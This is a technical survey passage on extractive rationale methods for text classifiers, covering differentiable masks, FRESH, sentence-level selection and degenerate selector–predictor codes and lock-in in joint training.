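HardKuma adapts an older softened mask, which REBAR also uses. The older mask's values are $z = \sigma(s/\tau)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $s = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log\frac{u}{1-u}$ combines the pick probability $p$ with the noise $u$. Maddison and colleagues called the resulting distribution Concrete, and Jang and colleagues called it Gumbel-softmax.

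The temperature $\tau$ controls how close the mask values come to 0 and 1. With $p = 0.5$ and $u = 0.8$, a temperature of 0.7 gives a mask value of 0.88, and a temperature of 0.1 gives 0.999999. The same change in temperature reduces the slope of the curve at that point from about 0.15 to about 0.00001. A low temperature therefore makes the mask nearly binary but removes most of the gradient, except on rare draws close to the threshold, where the curve is steep. At any temperature above zero, the predictor receives at least a little of every word in the text.

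L2X, which explains an already trained model, controls the rationale's length by drawing a fixed number of soft samples, each favoring one word, and keeping the largest value at each position. Louizos and colleagues stretched and clipped the Concrete distribution to produce exact zeros and ones, and used the resulting Hard Concrete gates to switch off parts of a network. Bastings and colleagues used the same stretching and clipping to select words, but replaced the Concrete distribution with the Kumaraswamy distribution.

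Straight-through gradients keep the mask binary, so the predictor receives each word either in full or not at all. The backward pass ignores the rounding step, which biases the gradient. The gradient reflects how the loss would respond to fading a word slightly, which may differ from the effect of removing it. CAR, a 2019 model that extracts a separate rationale for each class, uses this method.

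### A prior on the mask

Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, control the length through the training objective. Their selector picks whole sentences and uses Gumbel-softmax with a temperature of 0.7. The information bottleneck is a principle for compressing data: keep as little information as possible about the input $X$, but as much as possible about the label $Y$. For a rationale $R$, this means minimizing $I(X; R) - \beta I(R; Y)$, where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. Neither term is practical to compute, so they minimize a bound (with the weight $\beta$ now on the compression term):

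$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(y \mid z \odot x)\big] + \beta \sum_j \mathrm{KL}\big(p_j \,\|\, \pi\big).$$

The first term is the usual prediction loss. In the second, $p_j$ is the probability of picking sentence $j$, $\pi$ is the share of sentences that the researcher wants, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability is from the other:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_j \,\|\, \pi) = p_j \log\frac{p_j}{\pi} + (1-p_j)\log\frac{1-p_j}{1-\pi}.$$

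With $\pi = 0.2$, the penalty for a sentence is 1.61 if the selector is certain to pick it and 0.22 if the selector is certain to reject it. A selector that ignores the text and picks every sentence with probability 0.2 incurs no penalty.

The prior pulls the rate towards the target from both sides. The alternative, a penalty on any length above the target, does nothing to lengthen a rationale that has become too short. On BoolQ, with a target of 20 per cent, rationales averaged 4 per cent with the penalty and 22 per cent with the prior. On MultiRC, with a target of 25 per cent, the averages were 11 and 26 per cent. The prior also improved the predictions a little, with an F1 on FEVER of 84.7 compared with 83.3 for the penalty, though a model given the full text reached 89.5.

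With $\beta = 1$, the value that Paranjape and colleagues used, the objective as written penalizes firm choices by more than better predictions could reduce the loss. In a ten-sentence document, two certain picks and eight certain rejections incur a total penalty of 5.0, while random guessing on a two-class task has a prediction loss of only 0.69. This may be harmless because their test-time rule takes the sentences with the highest probabilities until it reaches the share $\pi$, so the selector only has to rank the sentences correctly.

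### Selection without sampling

SPECTRA, the method of Guerreiro and Martins, has no random draws at all. The selector gives each word a score $s_t$, and a separate layer finds the best mask under a hard limit of $B$ words. Without the limit on length, the score of a whole mask is

$$\sum_t s_t z_t + \sum_t r_t\, z_t z_{t+1},$$

where $r_t \geq 0$ is a small bonus for picking neighboring words. Choosing the single best binary mask would again give a derivative of zero almost everywhere. The layer therefore allows values between 0 and 1 and subtracts $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z \rVert^2$ from the score, which makes the solution change gradually with the scores while leaving many values at exactly zero.

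Without the bonus for neighbors, one can compute the solution by hand by subtracting the same number $\kappa$ from every score and clipping the results to between 0 and 1, using the smallest $\kappa \geq 0$ that satisfies the limit. Suppose that the words "looks pretty gross, actually" have scores of 0.3, 1.2, 1.9 and 0.1, and that the limit is two words. Then $\kappa = 0.25$ and the mask is 0.05, 0.95, 1 and 0, which adds up to 2. Because the mask is already at the limit, raising the score of "looks" by 0.02 raises its mask value by only 0.01 and lowers that of "pretty" by 0.01. These changes give the exact derivative.

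At test time Guerreiro and Martins divide the scores by 0.001, which in this example leaves only "pretty gross". During training, however, the predictor may still receive 5 per cent of "looks".

With the bonus included, the layer needs a dynamic program that goes through the text and counts the words selected so far. This is slow on long texts, and an epoch on IMDB took 600 seconds, compared with 120 for HardKuma. The limit is also the same percentage for every text, regardless of how many words are needed for the prediction. In runs with one seed, SPECTRA reached an F1 of 0.89 on IMDB with either 2 or 20 per cent of the words. On SST, where 2 per cent of an average sentence is less than one word, F1 was 0.58 at that limit and 0.80 at 10 per cent.

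The methods differ mainly in what the predictor receives during training and in how they control length.

| Method | What is random in training | Mask values in training | Length control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-function gradient | binary mask | 0 or 1 | penalty weight |
| Concrete / Gumbel-softmax | softened picks | fractions only | penalty weight, or number of draws in L2X |
| Straight-through | picks before rounding | 0 or 1, with a biased gradient | penalty weight |
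| Hard Concrete, HardKuma | stretched and clipped picks | 0, 1 or a fraction | expected length; target rate in HardKuma |
| Information bottleneck | softened picks | fractions only | prior $\pi$, then a fixed share at test time |
| SPECTRA | nothing | 0, 1 or a fraction | hard limit for each text |

### Five methods under the same conditions

Guerreiro and Martins trained five of these approaches with the same recurrent networks. The table gives averages over five seeds, with the lowest and highest values in brackets. Sparsemax is a form of attention that sets many weights to exactly zero, and like SPECTRA it needs no sampling.

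| Method | SST, F1 | Hotels, F1 | Beer, squared error | Beer, token F1 against human rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.019 | – |
| Score function | 0.76 (0.71–0.80) | 0.66 (0.62–0.69) | 0.018 (0.016–0.020) | 0.19 (0.13–0.30) |
| Gumbel-softmax | 0.70 (0.67–0.72) | 0.83 (0.73–0.92) | 0.026 (0.018–0.041) | 0.27 (0.14–0.39) |
| HardKuma | 0.80 (0.80–0.81) | 0.90 (0.88–0.92) | 0.019 (0.016–0.020) | 0.37 (0.00–0.90) |
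| Sparsemax | 0.82 (0.81–0.83) | 0.89 (0.87–0.92) | 0.019 (0.016–0.021) | 0.48 (0.41–0.55) |
| SPECTRA | 0.80 (0.79–0.81) | 0.91 (0.90–0.92) | 0.017 (0.016–0.019) | 0.61 (0.56–0.68) |

A differentiable mask is not enough by itself. Gumbel-softmax did worse than the score function on SST, beer reviews, AGNews and IMDB. The fixed rationale length at test time may be harder for a predictor that was trained on fractions of every word.

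HardKuma's task scores are as stable as SPECTRA's, but its rationales for beer reviews matched the human annotation almost perfectly or not at all, depending on the seed. The squared error barely changed, so a researcher who looked only at prediction error would not notice the problem. SPECTRA was more consistent, but its lead on beer is partly due to the annotations, which cover whole sentences and so favor a method that picks neighboring words. On hotel reviews, HardKuma matched the human rationales better, with a token F1 of 0.52 against SPECTRA's 0.37.

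Sparsemax predicts as well as either of them, but users can't set how much text it selects. Fusedmax, a variant that favors continuous text, selected from 14 to 100 per cent of the words on SST, depending on the random seed.

### Trouble with BERT

HardKuma did badly in the 2020 comparison by Jain and colleagues, where every model used BERT or a close variant. Its best average F1 on SST was 0.60, compared with 0.74 for the score-function model. Guerreiro and Martins later got 0.80 with the same method using a recurrent network.

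Jain and colleagues suggest that setting embeddings to zero may disrupt a transformer such as BERT, especially if training leaves its lower layers unchanged. They trained only the top two layers. The fixed rationale length at test time, which suits HardKuma badly, may also have contributed. The tuning was unequal too. Jain and colleagues searched for good penalty weights for the score-function model but ran HardKuma with its published defaults, reasoning that it adjusts its own penalty.

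Poor tuning probably doesn't fully explain the problem, because Chrysostomou and Aletras tuned a BERT version and found it at best comparable to a recurrent network. A small experiment by Paranjape and colleagues is consistent with the zeroed-embeddings explanation. They also used BERT, but their mask blocked attention to the unselected sentences in every layer. Replacing their usual distribution with the Kumaraswamy improved F1 on the development data from 79.4 to 81.8 on film reviews and from 83.3 to 84.9 on FEVER. However, they selected sentences rather than words, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

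### A transformer that explains itself

*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, from 2025, avoids both sampling and zeroed embeddings. A single transformer reads the full text and outputs a label, along with a mask for each class. The mask then blends each word's embedding with that of a padding token, which the network has learned to ignore:

$$\tilde{x} = m \odot x + (1 - m) \odot b,$$

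where $m$ is the mask for one class and $b$ is the padding. A second version reverses the mask and keeps only the complement. The same transformer classifies both versions. Training rewards masks for which the first version gives the correct label and the second gives it a low probability. These two losses change only the way the network produces masks. The classifier learns from the unaltered text alone, so a bad rationale early in training can't lead it astray.

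To obtain continuous phrases, the design uses a formula from *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, which fits a separate mask to each text after training. Each word $i$ has a weight $w_i$ and a width $\sigma_i$, and adds $w_i \exp(-d^2/\sigma_i)$ to the mask score of a word $d$ positions away. A word with a weight of 4 and a width of 4 adds 3.1 to the scores of its immediate neighbors and 1.5 to those of words two places away. An S-shaped curve then turns each word's total score into a value between 0 and 1.

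The paper compares this model with a two-part model of the 2016 type. INAS is a set of abstracts from invasion biology, each labelled with the hypothesis it addresses. For the token F1 scores, each method picked as many words as the human annotators had marked.

| Measure | Film reviews, 2016 type | Film reviews, 2025 model | INAS, 2016 type | INAS, 2025 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label F1 | 0.930 | 0.975 | 0.753 | 0.777 |
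| Token F1 against human rationales | 0.508 | 0.544 | 0.270 | 0.416 |
| Drop in label probability without the rationale | 0.210 | 0.851 | 0.367 | 0.697 |

Producing rationales did not reduce accuracy compared with an ordinary classifier, which scored 0.965 on the film reviews and 0.776 on INAS. The improvement on INAS comes partly from using a separate mask for each class, since abstracts in that dataset can have several labels.

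But this is no longer strictly a select-then-predict model. The classifier reads every word before it gives its label, so the architecture allows it to rely on words outside the rationale. Faithfulness now has to be shown by measurement, and the results are mixed. Removing the highest-scoring words lowers the probability of the correct label much more than it does in the 2016 type. Keeping only those words lowers it by 0.088 on average on INAS, but raises it by 0.052 in the 2016 type, whose predictor was trained on rationales.

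## Training the selector and the predictor separately

Sampled masks and differentiable masks both use the predictor's loss to train the selector. Jain and colleagues instead trained the two parts one after the other. Their method, FRESH (Faithful Rationale Extraction from Saliency tHresholding), still needs only labelled texts, because it uses importance scores from an ordinary classifier in place of word annotations.

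### The procedure

Training starts with a support model, a BERT classifier that learns to predict the label from the full text. FRESH uses this model only to score the words and discards its predictions. Jain and colleagues tried two kinds of score, one based on attention and one on gradients. BERT adds a marker at the start of every text and classifies from it. A word's attention score is the attention weight from this marker to the word in the next-to-last layer, averaged over BERT's parallel attention heads. The gradient score measures how strongly a small change in the word's embedding shifts the model's output.

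A simple rule then turns the scores into a mask by keeping either the $k$ words with the highest scores or the span of $k$ consecutive words with the highest total score. Suppose $k$ is 3 and part of the beer review has the following scores.

| | looks | pretty | gross | actually | like | swamp | water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Top three words | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
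| Best span of three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The best span has a total score of 0.55, compared with 0.80 for the top three words, and it leaves out "gross". Jain and colleagues set $k$ to the average share of text that human annotators marked, rounded to the nearest ten per cent, or to 20 per cent where there were no annotations. They also tried applying the share to the whole dataset, so that some texts kept more words than others. This made no significant difference for single words and lowered F1 by up to 0.04 for spans.

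Researchers can then train a tagger, another network that learns to reproduce the masks from the text. The tagger did not improve the results, but it lets researchers mix human annotations into the training. Finally, they train a new BERT classifier, the predictor, on the extracts and their labels. The predictor's loss is never used to train the selector, and there are no penalty weights to tune.

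### Why the scores need not be faithful

A year earlier, Jain and Wallace had argued that attention weights do not explain a model's output. FRESH can still use them to select the extract because the extract itself is the explanation, and the claim about it is only that the predictor received no other text. That would be true even if the selector picked words at random. "Faithful" therefore describes only the relation between the extract and the predictor, and the support model may have relied on quite different words.

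The choice of scoring method affects accuracy. Chrysostomou and Aletras reran FRESH with five scoring methods. On SST, with 20 per cent of the words selected, F1 ranged from 0.763 for gradients multiplied by the input to 0.877 for attention multiplied by its own gradient ("scaled attention"). The full-text model scored 0.901. On IMDB, with only 2 per cent of the words selected, F1 ranged from 0.597 to 0.879. The best method on text from the training dataset was not always the best on text from another dataset. When they trained on Yelp reviews and tested on SST, scaled attention had the lowest F1 of the five, 0.593, compared with 0.868 for the full-text model.

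They also expected scores that describe the support model well to produce better extracts. To check, they measured how much the support model's output changed when they kept or removed the top-scored words, and compared these results with FRESH's F1. Only four of 36 correlations were statistically significant. So a high F1 for FRESH is poor evidence that the scores describe the support model well, and vice versa.

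With a suitable scoring method, a predictor can classify about as well from the extracts as from the full text. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) reports an F1 of 0.971 on Yelp using DeepLift, compared with 0.969 for the full-text model. DeepLift compares each neuron's activation with its activation on an empty input.

### The 2020 comparison with joint training

Jain and colleagues compared FRESH with jointly trained models on five datasets, using BERT or a close variant throughout. For Evidence Inference they used only the abstracts of the trial reports. The table shows mean F1 over five seeds for the versions that pick single words, with the lowest and highest scores in brackets. "Joint training" is the 2016 design with the score-function gradient.

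| Dataset | Words kept | Full text | Joint training | FRESH, attention | FRESH, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 20% | 0.90 (0.89–0.90) | 0.74 (0.47–0.84) | 0.81 (0.80–0.82) | 0.68 (0.67–0.70) |
| AGNews | 20% | 0.94 (0.94–0.94) | 0.92 (0.90–0.92) | 0.91 (0.90–0.91) | 0.86 (0.85–0.86) |
| Evidence Inference | 10% | 0.73 (0.73–0.78) | 0.47 (0.38–0.53) | 0.66 (0.64–0.70) | 0.62 (0.61–0.64) |
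| Movies | 30% | 0.95 (0.93–0.97) | 0.87 (0.80–0.91) | 0.94 (0.93–0.95) | 0.93 (0.92–0.94) |
| MultiRC | 20% | 0.68 (0.68–0.69) | 0.64 (0.61–0.65) | 0.63 (0.62–0.64) | 0.66 (0.65–0.67) |

Jain and colleagues conclude that FRESH does better on average than joint training on every dataset except AGNews, where the two are comparable. This is true if one takes the best version of FRESH for each dataset. When FRESH uses only attention scores, joint training also matches it on MultiRC, and when it uses only gradient scores, joint training does better on SST. Anyone using FRESH on a new dataset therefore has to find out which scores suit it.

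The clearest gain from separate training is more consistent results across seeds. On SST, the best jointly trained run beat every FRESH run, but joint training depended heavily on the seed, while the best and worst runs of FRESH with attention scores differed by at most 0.02. FRESH varied more on Evidence Inference, where spans chosen by attention had the best mean of all, 0.68, but individual runs ranged from 0.59 to 0.73.

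The amount of text the predictor received varied far more across datasets than the percentage of words kept. An average SST sentence has 17 words, so 20 per cent is about three words. An average film review in the Movies data has 728 words, so 30 per cent is more than 200. It isn't surprising that the predictor does nearly as well with 200 words of a review as with all of it.

Jacovi and Goldberg measure the loss in accuracy as the increase in error relative to a full-text model. For FRESH, error rose by 90 per cent on SST, 50 per cent on AGNews and 20 per cent on Movies. They point out that people can highlight the grounds for a decision without deciding any worse, so a reader may not expect an explanation to reduce accuracy.

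The comparison also favored FRESH because the rationale length was fixed at test time. This put the jointly trained predictors at a disadvantage, while FRESH's predictor had trained on exactly that length. The baselines were the joint methods available in 2020. SPECTRA, which also trains both parts together, later came within 0.01 of FRESH's SST score with half as many words, though in a single run. So the results are good evidence against using the score-function gradient with BERT, but much weaker evidence against joint training in general. Joint training is still in use. *Learn from A Rationalist*, for example, adds a selection loss to the prediction loss and trains both networks on the sum.

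### What separation changes

In joint training, the selector's loss falls whenever its selections help the predictor, even if they help for a reason that no reader would recognize. FRESH removes this feedback by finishing the support model's training before the predictor exists, so the two cannot gradually develop a code that readers would not understand.

But the support model has learned to predict the label from the full text, and its scores reflect that. Chrysostomou and Aletras computed their gradients with respect to the support model's predicted class, so their selector picks the words that matter for an output the system has already produced. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a select-then-predict model can become "predict-select-predict", where a hidden first prediction determines the rationale. In FRESH, the first prediction is an explicit step.

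The predictor trains on the selector's output and can learn any regularity in it. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives an example that shows why the order of training doesn't prevent this. The input is three random bits, $a$, $b$ and $c$. With probability 0.9, the label equals $a$ if $c$ is 1 and $b$ if $c$ is 0. The selector picks $a$ when $c$ is 1 and $b$ when $c$ is 0, and never picks $c$.

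Someone who knows only $a$ can predict the label with accuracy $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.7$. A predictor trained on the picks is right 90 per cent of the time, because it receives $a$ only when the label follows $a$. The additional accuracy comes from $c$, which is not in the rationale. Hiding the positions of the picks from the predictor wouldn't help, since it only has to output the bit it receives. This can happen even if the selector is frozen before the predictor's training begins.

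Gradient scores would lead to much the same selection. A support model that had learned this rule could compute the probability that the label is 1 as

$$p = 0.1 + 0.8\,\big(c\,a + (1-c)\,b\big).$$

Its gradient is $0.8c$ for $a$, $0.8(1-c)$ for $b$ and $0.8(a-b)$ for $c$. With $k = 1$, FRESH would therefore pick $a$ when $c$ is 1 and $b$ when $c$ is 0, except that $c$ ties for first place when $a$ and $b$ differ. The selection is sensible because the label follows the picked bit, and no part of the system was trained to hide anything. But a reader who sees only "$a = 1$" cannot tell why the predictor is so confident.

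This is less worrying than a code made of commas and full stops, and the example does not show how often real extracts contain such signals. However, Jacovi and Goldberg found that a classifier given only FRESH's masks could predict FRESH's decisions somewhat better than chance.

They suggest that a selector could act as a true summarizer if it had no access to the final task, and note that no model at the time met this condition. *Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports* (Gupta, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to meeting it. Its selector learns to find sentences about features that experts consider relevant, such as pills at the scene or earlier overdoses. The selector's training labels come from a majority vote of three language models on each sentence and feature, not from the overdose label. A separate classifier then predicts whether the death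 was an overdose.

| Input to the classifier | F1, Llama 3.1 | F1, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Full report | 0.811 | 0.766 |
| Extracted sentences only | 0.778 | 0.765 |
| Both | 0.829 | 0.831 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the extracts alone are not sufficient. The Llama results support this, but the difference is negligible for Qwen3. The most accurate version gives the classifier the whole report as well as the extracts, so there is no longer a guarantee that the classifier used only the extracts.

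Gupta and colleagues also describe an error that separate training makes hard to correct. In one overdose case, the selector extracted only statements that no drugs had been found and that the family knew of no drug use, and the classifier misclassified it. With joint training, the loss on such cases would at least push the selector to extract different statements. Without that signal, a person has to notice the bad extract, which they regard as a point where experts can usefully step in.

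### Solving the task from each sentence

Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, got rid of the selector that reads the whole text. They split a document into sentences and had BERT solve the task from each sentence alone, together with the claim or question. One additional candidate contains the claim with no sentence at all. For each candidate $i$, the network outputs a score (a logit) for each label. The highest of these is the candidate's confidence $c_i$. Training then minimizes a weighted sum of the candidates' prediction losses $\ell_i$:

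$$w_i = \frac{e^{c_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{c_j/\tau}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_i w_i\,\ell_i.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights concentrate on one candidate. The weights must sum to one; otherwise training could lower the total without limit by making the confidences negative. At test time the model picks the candidate with the highest confidence and outputs its label.

One of their examples from FEVER is the claim that Joan Crawford had four marriages, which the document supports. The calculation below uses assumed logits and $\tau = 1$.

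| Candidate | Logit, supported | Logit, refuted | Weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence saying she married four times | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.91 | 0.02 |
| Sentence about her withdrawal from public life | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| Claim alone | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.97 |

The weighted loss is about 0.08. Training can reduce it further by improving the prediction from the first sentence or by lowering the confidence of the other two candidates. The whole computation is differentiable without the need to sample a mask or scale down an embedding.

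This design closes the hidden path in FRESH, at least at the level of sentences. Each sentence's confidence and label depend only on that sentence and the claim, so changing an unpicked sentence can alter the output only if that sentence becomes the most confident one and thus the new rationale. The design does not show which words within the sentence mattered.

On FEVER, the model had an F1 of 0.901, compared with 0.902 for BERT on the full document and 0.718 for the 2016 design. The sentence it selected matched the human evidence 80 per cent of the time. On MultiRC, it averaged 0.652, compared with 0.673 for BERT. One of the three MultiRC runs fell to 0.609 and never picked a sentence from the human rationale, so training was not fully stable even without random masks.

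Every MultiRC question is supposed to require at least two sentences, so these single-sentence results are suspiciously good. Glockner and colleagues examined the selected sentences and found that the model mostly accepted an answer when it shared many words with the sentence. They then removed the human-marked evidence from the passages and tested the full-text BERT model again. It still rejected 81.8 per cent of the false answers but accepted only 28.4 per cent of the true ones. A lack of support seems to be enough for a prediction of "false", and in such cases the selected sentence may only be the best of several irrelevant ones.

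The method failed on film reviews, with an F1 of 0.533 compared with 0.901 for BERT. It correctly classified 93 per cent of the negative reviews and 32 per cent of the positive ones. Reviewers often praise the actors for several sentences before concluding that the film is bad. Training must then either link a sentence of plain praise to the "negative" label or teach the model to give that sentence less weight. The model also can't resolve a pronoun such as "he" if the name is in another sentence. Glockner and colleagues recommend always showing the selected sentence in its context when the method is used in practice.

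## How joint training settles on uninformative rationales

In joint training, the selector's loss depends on a predictor that is still learning, and the predictor trains only on what the selector picks. Both perform poorly at first, and they can settle on a solution where the predictor outputs the right label but the rationale gives a reader almost no information. Researchers call this degeneration. The selector may pick everything or nothing, the two networks may converge on an arbitrary code, or the predictor may adapt so closely to poor rationales that better ones increase the loss.

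### Everything or nothing

If the length penalty is too weak, picking the whole text is the best solution. If it is too strong, or takes effect before the predictor has learned anything, every pick adds to the penalty without improving predictions, so the selector stops picking words. The predictor then receives blank texts and learns nothing about words, so picking them again would still not improve its predictions.

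*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* describes a milder version of this problem on the AskUbuntu questions. In the first epochs, almost every word had a probability below 0.5 of being picked. Sampling still passes some words to the predictor during training, but at test time the model takes the more likely option for each word, so it picks none. If each of 145 words had a probability of 0.1, the predictor would train on 14 or 15 words and receive none at test time. The score on development data then stays flat, so researchers can't use it to stop training before the predictor overfits. The remedy was to train a classifier on the full text, then train the selector with that classifier held fixed, and finally train everything together.

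Checking the selection rate reveals these failures, and setting a target rate or a hard limit on rationale length prevents most of them. The other two kinds of degeneration can occur even when the selection rate is normal.

### Agreeing on a code

In the simplest code, from the same paper, the selector picks only the first word of a text it classifies as negative and only the last word of one it classifies as positive. The predictor can then ignore the word's meaning and still be as accurate as the selector's hidden classification. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) notes that such a model effectively decides from the whole document.

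Codes can therefore achieve a very low training loss. On beer appearance with two classes, the 2016 model was 82.1 per cent accurate using 10 per cent of the words, while a classifier using the full text was 87.6 per cent accurate. A code could in principle close that gap with a single word. Better optimization would not prevent this and might make it more likely.

*FR* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes how the selector and predictor can come to use an uninformative token as a code for the label. An untrained selector may happen to pick a hyphen in some negative reviews. The predictor sees little else, so it learns to treat a hyphen as a sign of a negative review, and the selector then learns to pick hyphens in negative reviews. In one of the paper's examples, a reviewer complains of stale cereal grains in a beer's aroma. The entire rationale is "-", but the predicted label is correct.

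*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* reports an experiment that encouraged short rationales by penalizing the 2016 model for picking more than three pieces of text or 20 per cent of the words. The model tended to pick color words such as "dark-brown" and "yellow", and its picks for the swamp-water beer came from this experiment. Most appearance reviews open with the color, so a selector could use certain colors to signal each label. Accuracy was 76.4 per cent, compared with 82.3 per cent for the full text, so any such code didn't carry over well to new reviews. The evidence for a code is only suggestive, because color is part of a beer's appearance and "washed out yellow" is a real complaint.

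*Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* reports a clearer example, in which the network degenerated in most cases, usually by picking the first sentence for one class and a later sentence for the other. The paper discards every checkpoint at which the positions of the picked sentences differ between the classes by more than 20 per cent. This filter catches codes based on position but would miss one made of colors or hyphens.

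Joint training may be less likely to settle on uninformative rationales when the label is a number, because a rating gives the selector more feedback than a yes-or-no label. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* reports that the 2016 model reached 90.1 per cent precision on the original rating task and 86.1 per cent on the two-class version.

### Lock-in

Suppose the task is to judge a beer's smell, and the selector must pick either a sentence about its smell or one about its appearance. Yu, Zhang and colleagues call the problem interlocking, and the numbers in the table are from an illustration in their 2021 paper, *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*.

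| Loss | Predictor fitted to the smell sentence | Predictor fitted to the appearance sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Selector picks the smell sentence | 1 | 10 |
| Selector picks the appearance sentence | 20 | 2 |

The best outcome is a loss of 1, but if the predictor has so far trained on appearance sentences, neither network can lower the loss below 2 by changing alone. Switching to the smell sentence would raise the loss to 10, so the selector doesn't switch. The predictor therefore never receives smell sentences and doesn't learn about them.

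A selector can end up choosing the appearance sentence from a wide range of starting points. Let $p$ be the probability of picking the smell sentence. The expected loss is $20 - 19p$ with the first predictor and $2 + 8p$ with the second. If only these two predictors are available, the second is better until $p$ reaches 2/3. With the better predictor at each point, the loss rises from 2 at $p = 0$ to 7.3 at $p = 2/3$, then falls to 1 at $p = 1$. A selector that starts with even odds will move towards the appearance sentence because the loss falls in that direction whenever $p$ is below 2/3.

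Yu, Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this. For a fixed predictor, the expected loss is linear in the selection probabilities. Using the best predictor for each selection policy therefore means taking the minimum over many linear functions. That minimum is always concave, so a mixture of two policies never has a lower loss than the weighted average of their separate losses. Intuitively, one predictor that must handle both sentences can't do better than two predictors that each handle one.

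Concavity allows traps but doesn't guarantee them. A predictor that could learn both sentences perfectly would have a loss that falls in a straight line from 2 to 1, with no hill. The severity of lock-in therefore depends on how poorly the predictor learns the text it rarely receives.

To provoke this failure, Yu, Zhang and colleagues first trained the predictor on just the first sentence of each review, which is usually about appearance. That sentence contains the human rationale for aroma in only 0.5 per cent of the test reviews, and the one for palate in 0.2 per cent. After 20 epochs, they trained both networks as usual. The 2016 model then picked the first sentence in 80.5 per cent of reviews for aroma and in all of them for palate. Token F1 for palate was 0.6 per cent, yet the model classified 75.6 per cent of the reviews correctly.

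In a second test, they added a comma or a full stop to the start of each training review, with the mark matching the label 80 per cent of the time. When predicting palate ratings, the 2016 model again picked the first sentence of every review. On test reviews without the added marks, it was 82.0 per cent accurate, only 1.6 points below a model that mostly avoided this problem. Remarks about appearance predict the palate rating well enough that accuracy hardly reveals the problem.

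These starting points are deliberately bad, but in ordinary training for aroma or palate, the 2016 model picked "overall" remarks in more than 20 per cent of reviews during the first seven epochs. It usually recovered, at least partly.

### A second predictor for the leftover words

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* adds a complement predictor, which learns to predict the label from the unpicked words. If $\mathcal{L}_p$ is the predictor's loss and $\mathcal{L}_c$ the complement predictor's, the selector minimizes

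$$\mathcal{L}_p + \lambda_g \max\{\mathcal{L}_p - \mathcal{L}_c + h,\; 0\}$$

plus penalties on length and on the number of pieces. The second term is zero only if the complement predictor does worse than the predictor by at least the margin $h$. With $h = 0.2$ and losses of 0.4 and 0.5, for example, it is 0.1, and the selector can reduce it by moving evidence from the complement into the rationale. In practice, the training used accuracies in place of these two losses to keep the rewards bounded.

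The same paper proposes an introspective selector. A classifier first predicts the label from the full text, and the selector receives this prediction along with the text. This makes a hidden first decision about the label explicit, but it also gives the selector a label that it could encode in its choice of words. The table shows results for both changes on full beer reviews, with 10 per cent of the words selected, and on short extracts about appearance only.

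| Model | Full reviews: accuracy (%) | Full reviews: precision (%) | Extracts: accuracy from rationale (%) | Extracts: accuracy from complement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 design | 82.1 | 86.1 | 81.4 | 74.6 |
| With complement predictor | 83.5 | 86.5 | 82.9 | 73.2 |
| Introspective selector | 87.1 | 68.4 | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| Introspective, with complement predictor | 86.2 | 85.7 | 85.3 | 73.6 |

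Without the complement predictor, the introspective selector nearly matches the full-text classifier's accuracy, but its precision collapses, as one would expect if its selections were a code. Adding the complement predictor restores the precision and lowers accuracy by about one point. It makes much less difference to the plain 2016 design at this length, although it raised that design's recall from 80.0 to 85.2 per cent when 20 per cent of the words were selected.

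The rationales were still far from comprehensive. A classifier could predict the label from the leftover words 73.6 per cent of the time, compared with 51.3 per cent when nothing was left over. Two human evaluators did worse, guessing 58.0 per cent of the labels correctly from the leftover words, compared with 63.5 per cent from those left over by the 2016 model. On AskUbuntu, the introspective model with complement control scored 48.6 from the rationale and 48.4 from the leftover words, so the rationale was hardly more useful than what it left out. Yu, Zhang and colleagues later found that complement control gave a slightly lower token F1 than the 2016 design on beer appearance and palate, and a slightly higher one on aroma.

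Even in principle, requiring comprehensiveness does not rule out degeneration. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* argues that it does, because a rationale made of commas leaves all the real evidence in the complement. That argument holds when the selector replaces the evidence with a code, but the selector can also add a code to the evidence. Suppose it picks every opinion in a review plus one article, "the" if the review is negative and "a" if it is positive. The complement then holds only neutral words, with a gap where the article was, so the complement predictor has to guess. The rationale is sufficient and comprehensive, with only one extra word. Yet the predictor may base its label on the article alone, which is a much easier rule to learn than the meaning of "pretty gross". A reader would see a good rationale and have no reason to suspect that the predictor had ignored the opinions.

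The paper's theorem does not exclude this, because any selector that meets its conditions is a global optimum of the objective, and the selector with the extra article can meet them. Complement control does work against codes that depend only on position. The blanks show where the picked words were, so the complement predictor can learn a first-word or last-word code as easily as the predictor can.

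### Making a code easy to copy

Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, attack codes more directly. Their model, CAR, makes a case for each possible label. For the label "negative", one selector picks words from negative reviews. A second selector picks words from positive reviews and tries to make them look as if they came from negative ones. A discriminator receives a rationale $Z$ from either selector and estimates the probability $d(Z)$ that it came from a truly negative review. The discriminator minimizes

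$$-P(\text{neg})\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log d(Z) \mid \text{neg}\big] - P(\text{pos})\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1 - d(Z)) \mid \text{pos}\big].$$

Both selectors try to raise $d(Z)$, within limits on length and continuity. A matching game runs for the label "positive".

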